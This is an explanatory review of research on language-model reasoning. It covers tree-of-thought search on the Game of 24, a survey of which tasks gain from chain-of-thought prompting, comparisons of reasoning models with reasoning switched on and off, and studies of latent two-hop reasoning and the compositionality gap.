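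Yao and colleagues assigned generating and judging in the Game of 24 to different models to find out which job matters more. Wang, Jain and colleagues later did the same. The table shows the percentage of games solved.

| Generator | Evaluator | Yao and colleagues | Wang, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64 | 68 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31 | 30 |
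| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19 | 25 |

Yao and colleagues concluded that generation is the bottleneck. A weaker evaluator lowered scores by six to ten points, while a weaker generator lowered them by more than forty. The weaker evaluator was also much cheaper. Wang, Jain and colleagues paid about $34 for 100 games with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and $160 with GPT-4.

The search still needs an evaluator. When Wang, Jain and colleagues had the program keep branches at random, the tree solved none of the games, and even a perfect checker would have found a correct answer in only 4% of them. On this puzzle a mediocre evaluator works nearly as well as a strong one, presumably because positions are easy to judge. With two or three numbers left, a few trial calculations often show whether 24 can be reached.

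In a later paper, *Plan of Thoughts*, Liu (2024) used GPT-3.5 as the generator and GPT-4-Turbo as the evaluator. This pairing solved 89.4% of puzzles, while a similar one had solved about 30%. Liu's program searched adaptively for up to an hour per puzzle, spending more effort on promising branches. The models were newer versions, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a good evaluator and enough time can make up for a weak generator.

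### Where the tree adds little

In the third of the original tasks, creative writing, GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of four unrelated sentences it was given. In the tree search, the model sampled five plans, voted for one, wrote five passages from it and voted again. Some members of the research team then compared passages blind. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found the other 38 pairs about equally coherent. But having GPT-4 revise a direct answer up to five times worked just as well as the tree. GPT-4 gave the revised passages an average coherence score of 7.67 out of 10, against 7.56 for the tree's.

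In an appendix, Yao and colleagues applied the same plan-and-vote procedure to 100 questions each from two ordinary benchmarks, with no exemplars.

| | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51 | 86 | 90 |
| StrategyQA | 73 | 82 | 83 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the chain. Yao and colleagues explain that GPT-4 with a chain was already very good at such tasks, and that StrategyQA mainly tests whether the model knows the relevant facts. A search can't supply facts the model lacks. With only 100 questions, gains of four points and one point could also be due to chance. There was also no self-consistency baseline, so a plain vote over several chains might have matched the tree on GSM8K.

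*Tree of Thoughts* recommends tree search for tasks where chain-of-thought prompting struggles, since the search can require 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens. The appendix result has received much less attention than the jump from 4% to 74%, but it is more informative about typical questions.

### How good the evaluator has to be

Azarmehr and colleagues give a simple model of why search can beat independent chains. Suppose a solution takes *n* steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 1/2, and a failed step leads to a dead end. One chain succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so plain sampling needs about 2ⁿ chains. A program that can return to the last good step needs an average of two attempts per step, or 2*n* in total. That is 8 chains against 6 attempts for three steps, and about a million chains against 40 attempts for 20 steps.

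They also prove that, in this setting, the best program keeps the best partial solution so far and draws continuations from it until one is closer to the goal, then continues from that one. It doesn't need a wide tree. In their test on the Game of 24, a version of this method solved 81% of the games in the better of two runs, using 15,300 tokens per game.

The proof assumes a score that gives each partial solution's exact distance from the goal. If the scores contain independent random errors, the program can average them out by scoring each partial solution repeatedly. If the errors can fall in the worst possible places, even small ones remove the guarantee. GPT-4's judgment of "agend" looks more like the second kind of error, since asking again would probably produce the same answer. Repeated scoring also made little difference in the Game of 24 rerun, where the tree search solved 73% of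 the games with one rating per candidate and 74% with three.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate an evaluator must be for tree search to beat re-ranking, in which the model writes a few complete programs and the evaluator picks the best. Their model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short programs to solve GSM8K problems. They simulated evaluators of different quality by taking the correct verdict and reversing it at random. Tree search did consistently worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was 80% accurate or less, and began to do better only at about 90%.

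Few real evaluators were that good. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct one 94% of the time on GSM8K but only about 76% of the time on the database tasks. GPT-3.5 chose correctly between 64% and 72% of the time. With the best practical evaluator, a trained model that was also given each program's output, re-ranking scored 70.3% on one database benchmark and tree search scored 67.5%. With a perfect evaluator, tree search did better, scoring 76.2% against 71.0% for re-ranking. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

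A misleading score does more damage in tree search than in re-ranking because it affects earlier steps, not just the final choice. Chen and colleagues observed that when a wrong partial program gets a high score, the search continues from it and hardly explores the alternatives.

Language models also tend to rate their own answers as correct. When Wang, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its answers were right, it accepted 99% of its correct answers on GSM8K but identified only 16% of the wrong ones, and only 3% of the wrong ones on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions. If the model accepts nearly every answer, the search has little basis for choosing between branches. This may be the main reason the Game of 24 result doesn't carry over to other tasks.

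One remedy is to train a separate model, known as a process reward model, to score each step. Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. Tree search used more computation than sampling complete solutions and choosing the highest-scoring one, but showed no statistically significant improvement. The scores became less reliable deeper in the search, where tree search depends on them most. The study used only 23 problems, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain.

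*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that search often brings gains of 10 to 40% in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but only marginal gains in open-ended writing. When the scores guiding the search track correctness poorly, more search can even lower accuracy. For easy or short problems, they recommend re-ranking or a vote over a few chains. The 10 to 40% gains are measured against a single greedy answer, so they include any improvement that plain sampling would have achieved with the same computation. Wei, Zhang and colleagues call for papers to report separately the computation used for generating, evaluating and checking, because published comparisons often mix them.

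### Larger trees and programmed checks

Researchers have since extended tree-of-thought search, according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026). Some changed its structure so that branches can merge or several trees can grow in parallel. Others improved the scoring and the search procedure.

*Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 100% on the Game of 24. Its method works forward from the four numbers and backward from 24 until the two meet. An ordinary program checks whether they match, with no further calls to the language model, so the perfect score partly measures the program.

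The original 74% also depends on the setup. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites another study in which tree-of-thought search with GPT-4 solved only 41% of 100 randomly chosen games, even though a random sample should be easier than games 901 to 1,000. In *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), tree search with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 24% to 31% of games, even after the model was trained on similar puzzles.

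*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) criticizes existing tree-of-thought prompting methods for fixing the number of steps in advance, so the model uses too many steps on some problems and too few on others. A reasoning model adjusts the number of steps as it writes.

### Searching within one trace

Reasoning models now do much of this searching themselves, within a single trace. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes one way to teach them this, which is to train a model on records of tree searches so that it learns to search inside a chain of thought.

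Backtracking in a single trace isn't necessarily the best use of computation. Qin and colleagues compared it with parallel sampling, under the same computing budget, on CountDown, which is the Game of 24 with a variable target, and on Sudoku with about 60 empty cells. For each puzzle, they trained one small model on complete records of a depth-first search, including dead ends, and another on correct solutions alone. The first model searched within one long trace, while the second produced many separate answers and a perfect checker picked out any that were right.

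Parallel sampling did better than backtracking on CountDown at every budget, but backtracking did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the depth of the search. This agrees with Azarmehr and colleagues' calculation that returning to the last good step saves little in a three-step search and a great deal in a 60-step one. Qin and colleagues also found that the CountDown model had learned the search patterns of the program that produced its training records, and that program solved only 57% of the puzzles. Leaving one step of each search unwritten raised the model's performance to that of parallel sampling.

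After reinforcement learning, however, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the CountDown puzzles, more than the program it had learned from, and its search no longer resembled that program's. The other model became much better on its first attempt, but its answers grew so similar that additional samples helped less. These models had only 17 million weights for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku, so the results may not hold for large models. Still, they suggest one reason why reinforcement learning and long traces appear together in current reasoning models.

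Reasoning models have also played the Game of 24 without an external tree search. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set and 27% of a harder one. It made no arithmetic mistakes on the harder set but often wrongly answered that no solution existed. Some other models got stuck in seemingly endless chains of reasoning. Later that year, *A Fragile Number Sense* tested three reasoning models on an easier and a harder set.

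| Model | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 32% |

These puzzles differ from the 100 that Yao and colleagues used, so the scores aren't directly comparable to the 74% reached with tree-of-thought search. Still, GPT-4 solved only 4% with chain-of-thought prompting in 2023, so training seems to have supplied much of what the external search once did. Much stronger models have since replaced all those tested.

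It is still unclear whether tree-of-thought prompting would help today's reasoning models. A fair test would give the same model the same number of tokens for a tree search as for one longer trace or several parallel traces, and none of these studies does that with a 2026 model. The evidence suggests that a tree would help little, if at all, on questions the model already answers well, and might do harm if the model has to judge its own steps without a reliable check. A tree seems most likely to help on deep problems where a program can test partial solutions. An external program also records which branches it has tried, so it would not stop while some remained unexplored, as o1 did.

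## One hundred and ten papers compared: which tasks gain from a chain of thought

Researchers developed chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting largely on arithmetic and puzzles, where they had good reason to expect written steps to help. Many later papers compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering on other kinds of task, often in a single row of a larger table. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) gathered these comparisons to find out which tasks gain.

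*To CoT or Not to CoT?* starts with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning (ICLR) and two on language processing (EACL and NAACL). A keyword search found 516 that mentioned chains of thought at least twice. A manual review of those found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper tried several prompts, the survey uses the best one of each kind, so that a badly worded baseline does not inflate the gain. It excludes self-consistency, tree of thoughts and systems with outside tools, so its figures describe single chains.

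They then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by what each task required, without considering the scores. Symbolic tasks, which a program could solve, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, gained 14.2 points on average. Mathematical tasks gained 12.3 points and logical tasks 6.9. Across these three categories, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9. Across the other categories, which include commonsense questions, multi-hop questions, translation and text classification, it rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

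The other tasks also left plenty of room for improvement, so a ceiling effect can't explain the difference. Sprague and colleagues do not count the 0.7-point gain as a success for chain of thought, because a chain uses more computation than a direct answer.

Most of the ten largest gains outside the three categories were on tasks that involve some calculation or logic. The largest was on BIG-Bench Hard, which includes a navigation task that mainly requires counting steps. A few gains had no such explanation, including one on a task where the model had to state how confident it was.

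### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

Published comparisons reflect what researchers chose to test, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own. They used 20 datasets to test 14 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when the prompts included no examples.

| Category | Examples | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Gain |
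|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | School and university exam questions | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSiQue, law school admission tests | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Models scored much higher on GSM8K with a chain of thought than when they answered directly. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4%, and even GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 95.8%.

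Leaving out GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the study counted as mathematical, raises the average mathematical gain to about 37 points. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA with either prompt, about the same as random guessing among four options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the study, got 25.9% with direct answering and 25.4% with a chain. Such uniform scores suggest a fault in the setup or the scoring, so the GPQA result is weak evidence about chains.

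In the three categories with small gains, the researchers tested whether a chain of thought significantly improved each model's results on each dataset. Of the 182 comparisons, 59 showed a significant improvement, and 26 of those were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two large collections of exam questions. Ten models improved significantly on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, which consists of stories with an underlying logical structure, such as murder mysteries in which the culprit must have a motive, the means and an opportunity. GPT-4o solved 70.8% of the mysteries when answering directly and 87.6% with a chain.

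Some small gains and losses may come from the prompt or the scoring program. On MuSR's team-allocation problems, a chain of thought lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 55.2% to 48.8% when the prompts had no exemplars. When both prompts included one exemplar, the chain raised the score from 54.4% to 90.0%. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the last step of these problems is easier to show in an example than to describe in an instruction. They treat this as an exception, since exemplars rarely changed which datasets benefited from a chain of thought.

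On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored more than six points lower with a chain of thought than with direct answers. However, the scoring program found no answer in 8.6% of the chains, compared with 1.1% of the direct answers. If those responses were counted as wrong, that difference could account for the whole drop.

### The equals sign

MMLU covers subjects from elementary mathematics to medical genetics, so an overall gain on it shows little about which kinds of question benefit from a chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that separated the questions a chain helped with from the rest. They trained a simple classifier on the words in questions and responses, which led them to the equals sign. That symbol alone was as good as the whole classifier at predicting whether a chain would help.

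"To CoT or not to CoT?" divided MMLU's questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. With Llama 3.1 70B, about a tenth of the questions fell into the group with the sign, and they accounted for 94% of the improvement from chain of thought, which was only 1.9 points in total. This seems to be the basis for the paper's widely repeated statement that as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU comes from such questions.

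On MMLU, the share was 10% for Llama 2 7B, 58% for GPT-4o and 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62% across models. On MMLU Pro, where roughly 40% of questions had the sign, the median was about 89%. The 95% is close to the top of the range on MMLU but fairly typical of MMLU Pro.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy on MMLU by 4.2 points. Questions with an equals sign contributed 2.4 of those points, though they made up only 10.3% of the questions. Accuracy therefore rose by about 23 points on those questions and by about two points on the rest.

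The equals sign is of limited use for deciding in advance whether to ask for a chain of thought, because it may not appear until the model has written one. It also doesn't show whether any benefit came from setting up an equation, solving it, or both.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

To separate these two contributions, Sprague and colleagues divided problem-solving into planning, which turns the question into a formal description, and execution, which uses that description to work out the answer. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. A plan for finding the true number could be the line of code "people = 48 / 1.2", and execution is the division that gives 40.

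They compared direct answering and an ordinary chain of thought with three methods in which the model first wrote a plan. The plan was a Python program for arithmetic problems and a set of logical statements for logic problems. The model then answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to an external solver (a Python interpreter for arithmetic and the automated theorem prover Z3 for logic). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 70B.

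| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (deductive) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then step-by-step solution | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then external solver | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

GSM8K-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers, while ContextHub and FOLIO ask whether a conclusion follows from given statements.

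On GSM8K, having a plan raised accuracy by only three points when the model then had to answer immediately. The plans were mostly good, since running programs of this kind in Python gave 94.4% accuracy. But the model couldn't carry out several operations without writing down the intermediate results. This agrees with the 2022 ablation on LaMDA, in which writing only an equation before the answer did not raise accuracy on GSM8K.

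Planning mattered more in some of the logic tests. On the ContextHub problems in the table, a plan followed by an immediate answer raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 23.0% to 55.8%, and an ordinary chain of thought raised it to 73.0%. Carrying out the steps therefore explains most of the gain in arithmetic but less of it in logic.

The external solver helped most when a plan was easy to formalize but hard to execute. A language model has to predict each digit of a large product and can get one wrong, while a Python interpreter calculates it exactly. The solver therefore scored 20 points higher than the chain of thought on GSM8K-Hard. But it scored 26 points lower there than on GSM8K. Larger numbers are no harder for Python, so something besides arithmetic must also have gone wrong, perhaps in the plans or in the dataset's reference answers.

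On ordinary GSM8K, where the numbers are small, chain of thought did slightly better than the solver with three of the four models in this part of the study. The solver also had no advantage on FOLIO. The solver, Z3, couldn't run 16.7% of the plans that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for it, or 46.8% of those from Mistral 7B, and the researchers replaced the missing answers with random guesses. FOLIO's sentences are evidently hard to translate into the logic the solver needs.

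Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is a poor but universal approximation to a symbolic solver. Their results support this for calculation and for logic problems that translate easily into formal notation. Commonsense questions have no agreed formal system, and so no solver to compare against, so the experiment does not show why chains of thought help so little on them.

### No overall gain on MuSiQue

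The 14 models averaged 63.5% on MuSiQue with direct answering and 62.4% with a chain of thought, even though the task might seem well suited to chains because the answer to one hop feeds the next. Six models improved with a chain and eight got worse. GPT-4o rose from 70.1% to 73.5%, while Qwen 2 72B fell from 69.0% to 56.3%. Without Qwen 2 72B, the two averages are nearly identical.

GPT-4o judged whether each answer meant the same as the accepted one, so the scores aren't comparable with exact-match or F1 scores. The scoring program found an answer in all of Llama 3.1 8B's direct responses but failed to find one in 8.3% of its chains. That model's two-point loss is therefore weak evidence about its reasoning.

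The paper doesn't state whether the models received MuSiQue's paragraphs with the questions. They probably did, because Llama 2 7B, the weakest model in the study, answered 36.1% correctly without writing any steps, which would be surprisingly high if it had to answer from memory. It is still unclear whether the models received all 20 paragraphs or only the gold ones, and finding the evidence is much harder with 20.

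The result is evidence that a chain does not automatically help with a question that has several steps. When the paragraphs were in the prompt, the models could often connect the facts without writing out intermediate steps, and each connection needed little or no calculation. This fits the execution account. A GSM8K problem may have as few steps as a MuSiQue question, but its steps produce new numbers that the model has to keep track of.

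A single average weighted toward two-hop questions can't show how the effect changes with the number of hops. It also can't separate failures to find a fact from failures to combine facts, or show what happens when a model uses its chain to search for more documents.

### How fair the comparison was

Fifteen of the 20 datasets let the model choose from a fixed set of answers, either multiple-choice options (12 datasets) or labels such as "true" and "false" (three). A model can sometimes recognize the right option without working it out, and guessing gives direct answering a minimum score that it doesn't have on GSM8K. This probably makes the difference between mathematics and other subjects look larger than it is.

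Answer format isn't the main explanation, though. MMLU's elementary mathematics questions are also multiple-choice, and a chain of thought raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on them from 46.8% to 88.4%. BiGGen Bench requires free-form responses, but when the models planned before responding, the average share of responses scoring at least 4 out of 5 rose only from 71.5% to 72.3%.

The two methods also used different amounts of computation. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o wrote over 1,000 characters on average before answering a CommonsenseQA question, and its accuracy was 0.8 points lower than when it answered directly. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by combining direct answers to several prompts. Such a test would probably shrink the small gains outside mathematics and logic, but it seems unlikely to close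 a gap of 40 or 60 points on GSM8K.

Some of the test questions may also have been in the models' training data. Memorized answers help most when a model answers directly, because it no longer has to work the answer out, so they could hide some of the benefit of a chain of thought.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. All 14 were ordinary instruction-trained models, and the published comparisons excluded models trained specifically to write chains of thought. The results therefore show what a prompt adds to models from 2023 or 2024, and reasoning models need separate tests.

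### Twenty-five attempts at each question

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School, tested both kinds of model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt asked for an answer without any explanation, and another added "Think step by step."

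Among the five non-reasoning models, average accuracy rose most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7 points). The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement is another reason to distrust the flat GPQA scores in the earlier study.

The results were different when Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions a model got right all 25 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still improved, by 10.1 points, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The other three models got significantly worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, or 34 fewer questions answered perfectly.

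A chain of thought can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it answers correctly every time. Suppose it raises the number of correct attempts on a hard question from 5 out of 25 to 15, but lowers the number on an easy one from 25 to 24. The average rises, but the easy question no longer has a perfect score. A model with even a 2% chance of error on each attempt has only about a 60% chance of getting all 25 right. A single test run would not reveal this loss of consistency, which matters to anyone who needs the same correct answer every time.

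Meincke and colleagues also tested models with neither instruction. Many of the models wrote some steps anyway, so asking them to think step by step made little difference. Much of the apparent gain from chain-of-thought prompting in newer models may therefore come from the harm done by forbidding them to write steps. The same may be true of the 14-model study, which also told models to answer immediately.

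The three reasoning models gained very little from the prompt. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose share of perfectly answered questions also fell by 13.1 points. Responses took 20% to 80% longer. The experiment measured only the effect of adding an instruction, on one set of science questions, so it can't show whether built-in reasoning helps more with some tasks than with others.

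### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without their built-in reasoning, which allows a more direct comparison. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested such models in both modes on easy and hard tasks. The easy set had 1,327 general questions from 72 fields, such as how many centimeters are in a meter, and 133 simple mathematics problems. The hard set had 550 generated problems, including games, graph problems and logic puzzles, and 60 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with reasoning off and then on.

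| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 → 93.8 | 6.9 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 → 98.1 | 14.0 → 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9 → 98.3 | 18.9 → 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 → 99.3 | 32.1 → 58.3 |

This contrast is partly guaranteed by how the researchers built the two sets. They kept a general question in the easy set only if another model, Llama 4 Maverick, answered it correctly in all eight attempts. For the generated problems in the hard set, they kept only task types on which Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning beat the far larger Qwen3-235B without it by more than ten points. They didn't use Claude Sonnet 4 to select either set, so its 26-point gain is better evidence that reasoning helps on such problems, though it can't show how common these problems are in ordinary use.

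All four models in the table did slightly better on the easy questions with reasoning, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe it as wasted effort that brings similar or even lower accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's error rate fell by nearly three quarters, from 2.6% to 0.7%, using about 700 extra tokens per question. The Qwen3 models used more than 1,500. Whether the extra tokens are worthwhile depends on how much a mistake matters.

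With reasoning switched off, these models still wrote out steps on the hard tasks, using about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per problem, compared with 12,000 to 14,000 with reasoning on. The right-hand column therefore mostly compares a short chain of thought with a long one. On problems like these, the longer chain brought large gains.

How much a longer chain helps depends on the kind of reasoning. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, 2025) studied tasks in which a model has to infer a pattern from examples in its prompt, and found that chains did worse than direct answering. The model was poor at working out the pattern in words, and its attempts introduced errors. What it had picked up from the examples without stating it partly made up for these errors. Reasoning models used much more computation but did not fully overcome the problem.

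## Two-hop questions answered from memory, with and without written steps

A model can correctly complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, yet fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which doesn't mention Lennon. If the model writes his name first, it then only has to answer an ordinary question about John Lennon. If it has to answer immediately, the network must represent Lennon internally in a form that its later layers can use. Researchers call this latent reasoning because none of it appears in the text.

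Chain of thought brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, where the models probably had the relevant paragraphs in the prompt. Chain of thought helps much more when a model must recall every fact from its weights.

### The compositionality gap and self-ask

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They took the two-hop questions whose parts a model could answer separately and calculated how often it got the combined question wrong:

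compositionality gap = 1 − (both parts and the combination correct) / (both parts correct)

The gap was about 40% for the GPT-3 models of the time, and it did not narrow as the models grew. Larger models recalled more single facts, but their two-hop accuracy improved more slowly.

Press and colleagues also introduced self-ask, a chain of thought with a fixed layout. The exemplars show a model writing a follow-up question and an intermediate answer, repeating this if needed, and then answering the original question. To find the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the model would ask who performed the song, answer John Lennon, ask who his spouse was, and answer Yoko Ono. Ordinary chains of thought narrowed the gap, and self-ask narrowed it further. Because each follow-up is a complete question, a program can also send it to a search engine and insert the result as the intermediate answer.

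Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) report in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that the gap has since narrowed in larger models. They used 100 examples from each of four tasks, such as finding the author's birth year from a book's title.

| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion weights | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion weights | 74% → 49% |
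| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini (reasoning model) | 49% → 18% |

Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and Llama 3 showed none between the model with 70 billion weights and the instruction-trained one with 405 billion. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 40% for GPT-3, because Press and colleagues asked questions in full sentences, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model ten pairs of inputs and outputs and then a new input, so it also had to work out the task. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 still had a gap of 31% even though it could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

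The gap is wider on questions with more than two hops. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted questions of two to four hops by whether a model could answer the whole question and each of its parts. Their counts imply that Llama 3 8B has a gap of 41% on two-hop questions and 59% on both three-hop and four-hop questions. For the older GPT-J-6B, the implied gap is 56% on two hops, 73% on three and 81% on four.

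### Recalling the first fact early enough

These models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Within a single pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Suppose the network identifies Lennon at layer 20, but the layers that could supply his spouse are around layer 10. Those layers have already run, so the network can't use them for the second look-up in that pass.

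In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it gave Yoko Ono in reply to "The spouse of Imagine is". They then read the models' internal states with Patchscopes, a technique that copies a state into a second prompt to get the model to describe the person or thing the state represents.

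When Llama 3 8B answered a two-hop question correctly, the bridge entity, which links the two facts, became readable at around layer 9 on average, and the final answer at around layer 13 or 14. When the model could recall both facts separately but failed the combined question, the bridge entity became readable later, at around layer 12. Three of the other five models also showed a delay, mostly a smaller one, while in the remaining two the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier when they failed. Patchscopes, the method used to read the layers, recovered the bridge entity in only 41% to 78% of cases, so it is unclear what happened in the rest.

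Biran and colleagues then tested the explanation by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the computation continue. This "back-patching" gives the model another chance to use layers it has already passed. It could correct up to 66% of the failures. That figure is an upper limit because a failure counted as corrected if any choice of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer network offers hundreds of choices. As with the best-of-100 score in the Game of 24, a right answer was within reach, but the model had no way to find it.

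Some correct answers may not involve the bridge entity. In Llama 3 3B, Khandelwal and Pavlick could detect the intermediate word when the model found an antonym and translated it into Spanish, but they found no sign of the director when it went from a film to its director's birth year. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate result was detectable. Their method may have missed some intermediate results, but the model may also have learned certain combinations as single facts.

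### Training models on invented facts

That possibility makes real facts hard to study. If a model has read that Yoko Ono was married to the singer of "Imagine", a correct answer shows only memory. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by training models on invented people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the two facts from separate documents, in 30 different wordings, and then had to say where Russ's spouse was born.

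For 450 of the 693 sets of facts, the training data also included the combined question, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The combined questions for the other 243 sets were used only for testing. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B all recalled the single facts. They did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they didn't.

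The order of the layers can't fully explain this failure. If the facts were spread evenly through the network, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training its lower layers on the first facts and its middle layers on the second, but the model still couldn't combine them. Training it to represent the bridge entity internally didn't help with new questions either.

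Llama 3 8B did better than chance if the two facts appeared in the same training document, or if the prompt supplied them. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after training on the fact that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of her favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered over 99% of the questions about the invented fact, about 65% of those about the real one and roughly 20% of those that required both. It therefore combined the facts in a little under a third of the cases where it could probably recall both. This is still good evidence of latent reasoning, because nobody had written about Nadia's favorite language before.

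Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the two roles of the bridge entity. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to start from "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. This training doesn't require the internal state that leads to the output "Hay" to work as a starting point for another look-up.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in a small eight-layer network that they trained from scratch on symbols. The training data contained every individual fact but only some of the two-hop combinations. The network eventually answered new combinations if their second fact had been the second hop of another combination in training, whether or not their first fact had been part of one. If the second fact had only appeared alone, the network failed however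 long it trained.

The reason seems to be that the lower layers already find the answer when a question needs only a single fact, so the upper layers are trained only to convert that answer into output, never to look up the fact from an internal state. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by running the same four layers twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second. This "looped" network generalized to every type of combination, since the layers that had learned the single facts could now also perform the second look-up.

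This may also explain the results with invented people. The test facts about Hay had never been the second half of a combination, while ordinary text probably refers to the creator of Scala in many indirect ways. If so, an invented fact should be harder to use as the second fact in a combination than as the first. The experiment with Nadia can't confirm this, because the invented fact always came first.

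Learning to combine facts without written steps also gets harder as questions get longer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on questions of two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, but the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. Starting with easier questions reduced the data needed but didn't eliminate the problem.

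### Answers that appear before the bridge

The accounts so far assume that a network identifies the bridge entity before the answer. Liu and colleagues challenged this with Patchscopes readings from GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions the models had answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the expected order held. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, however, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

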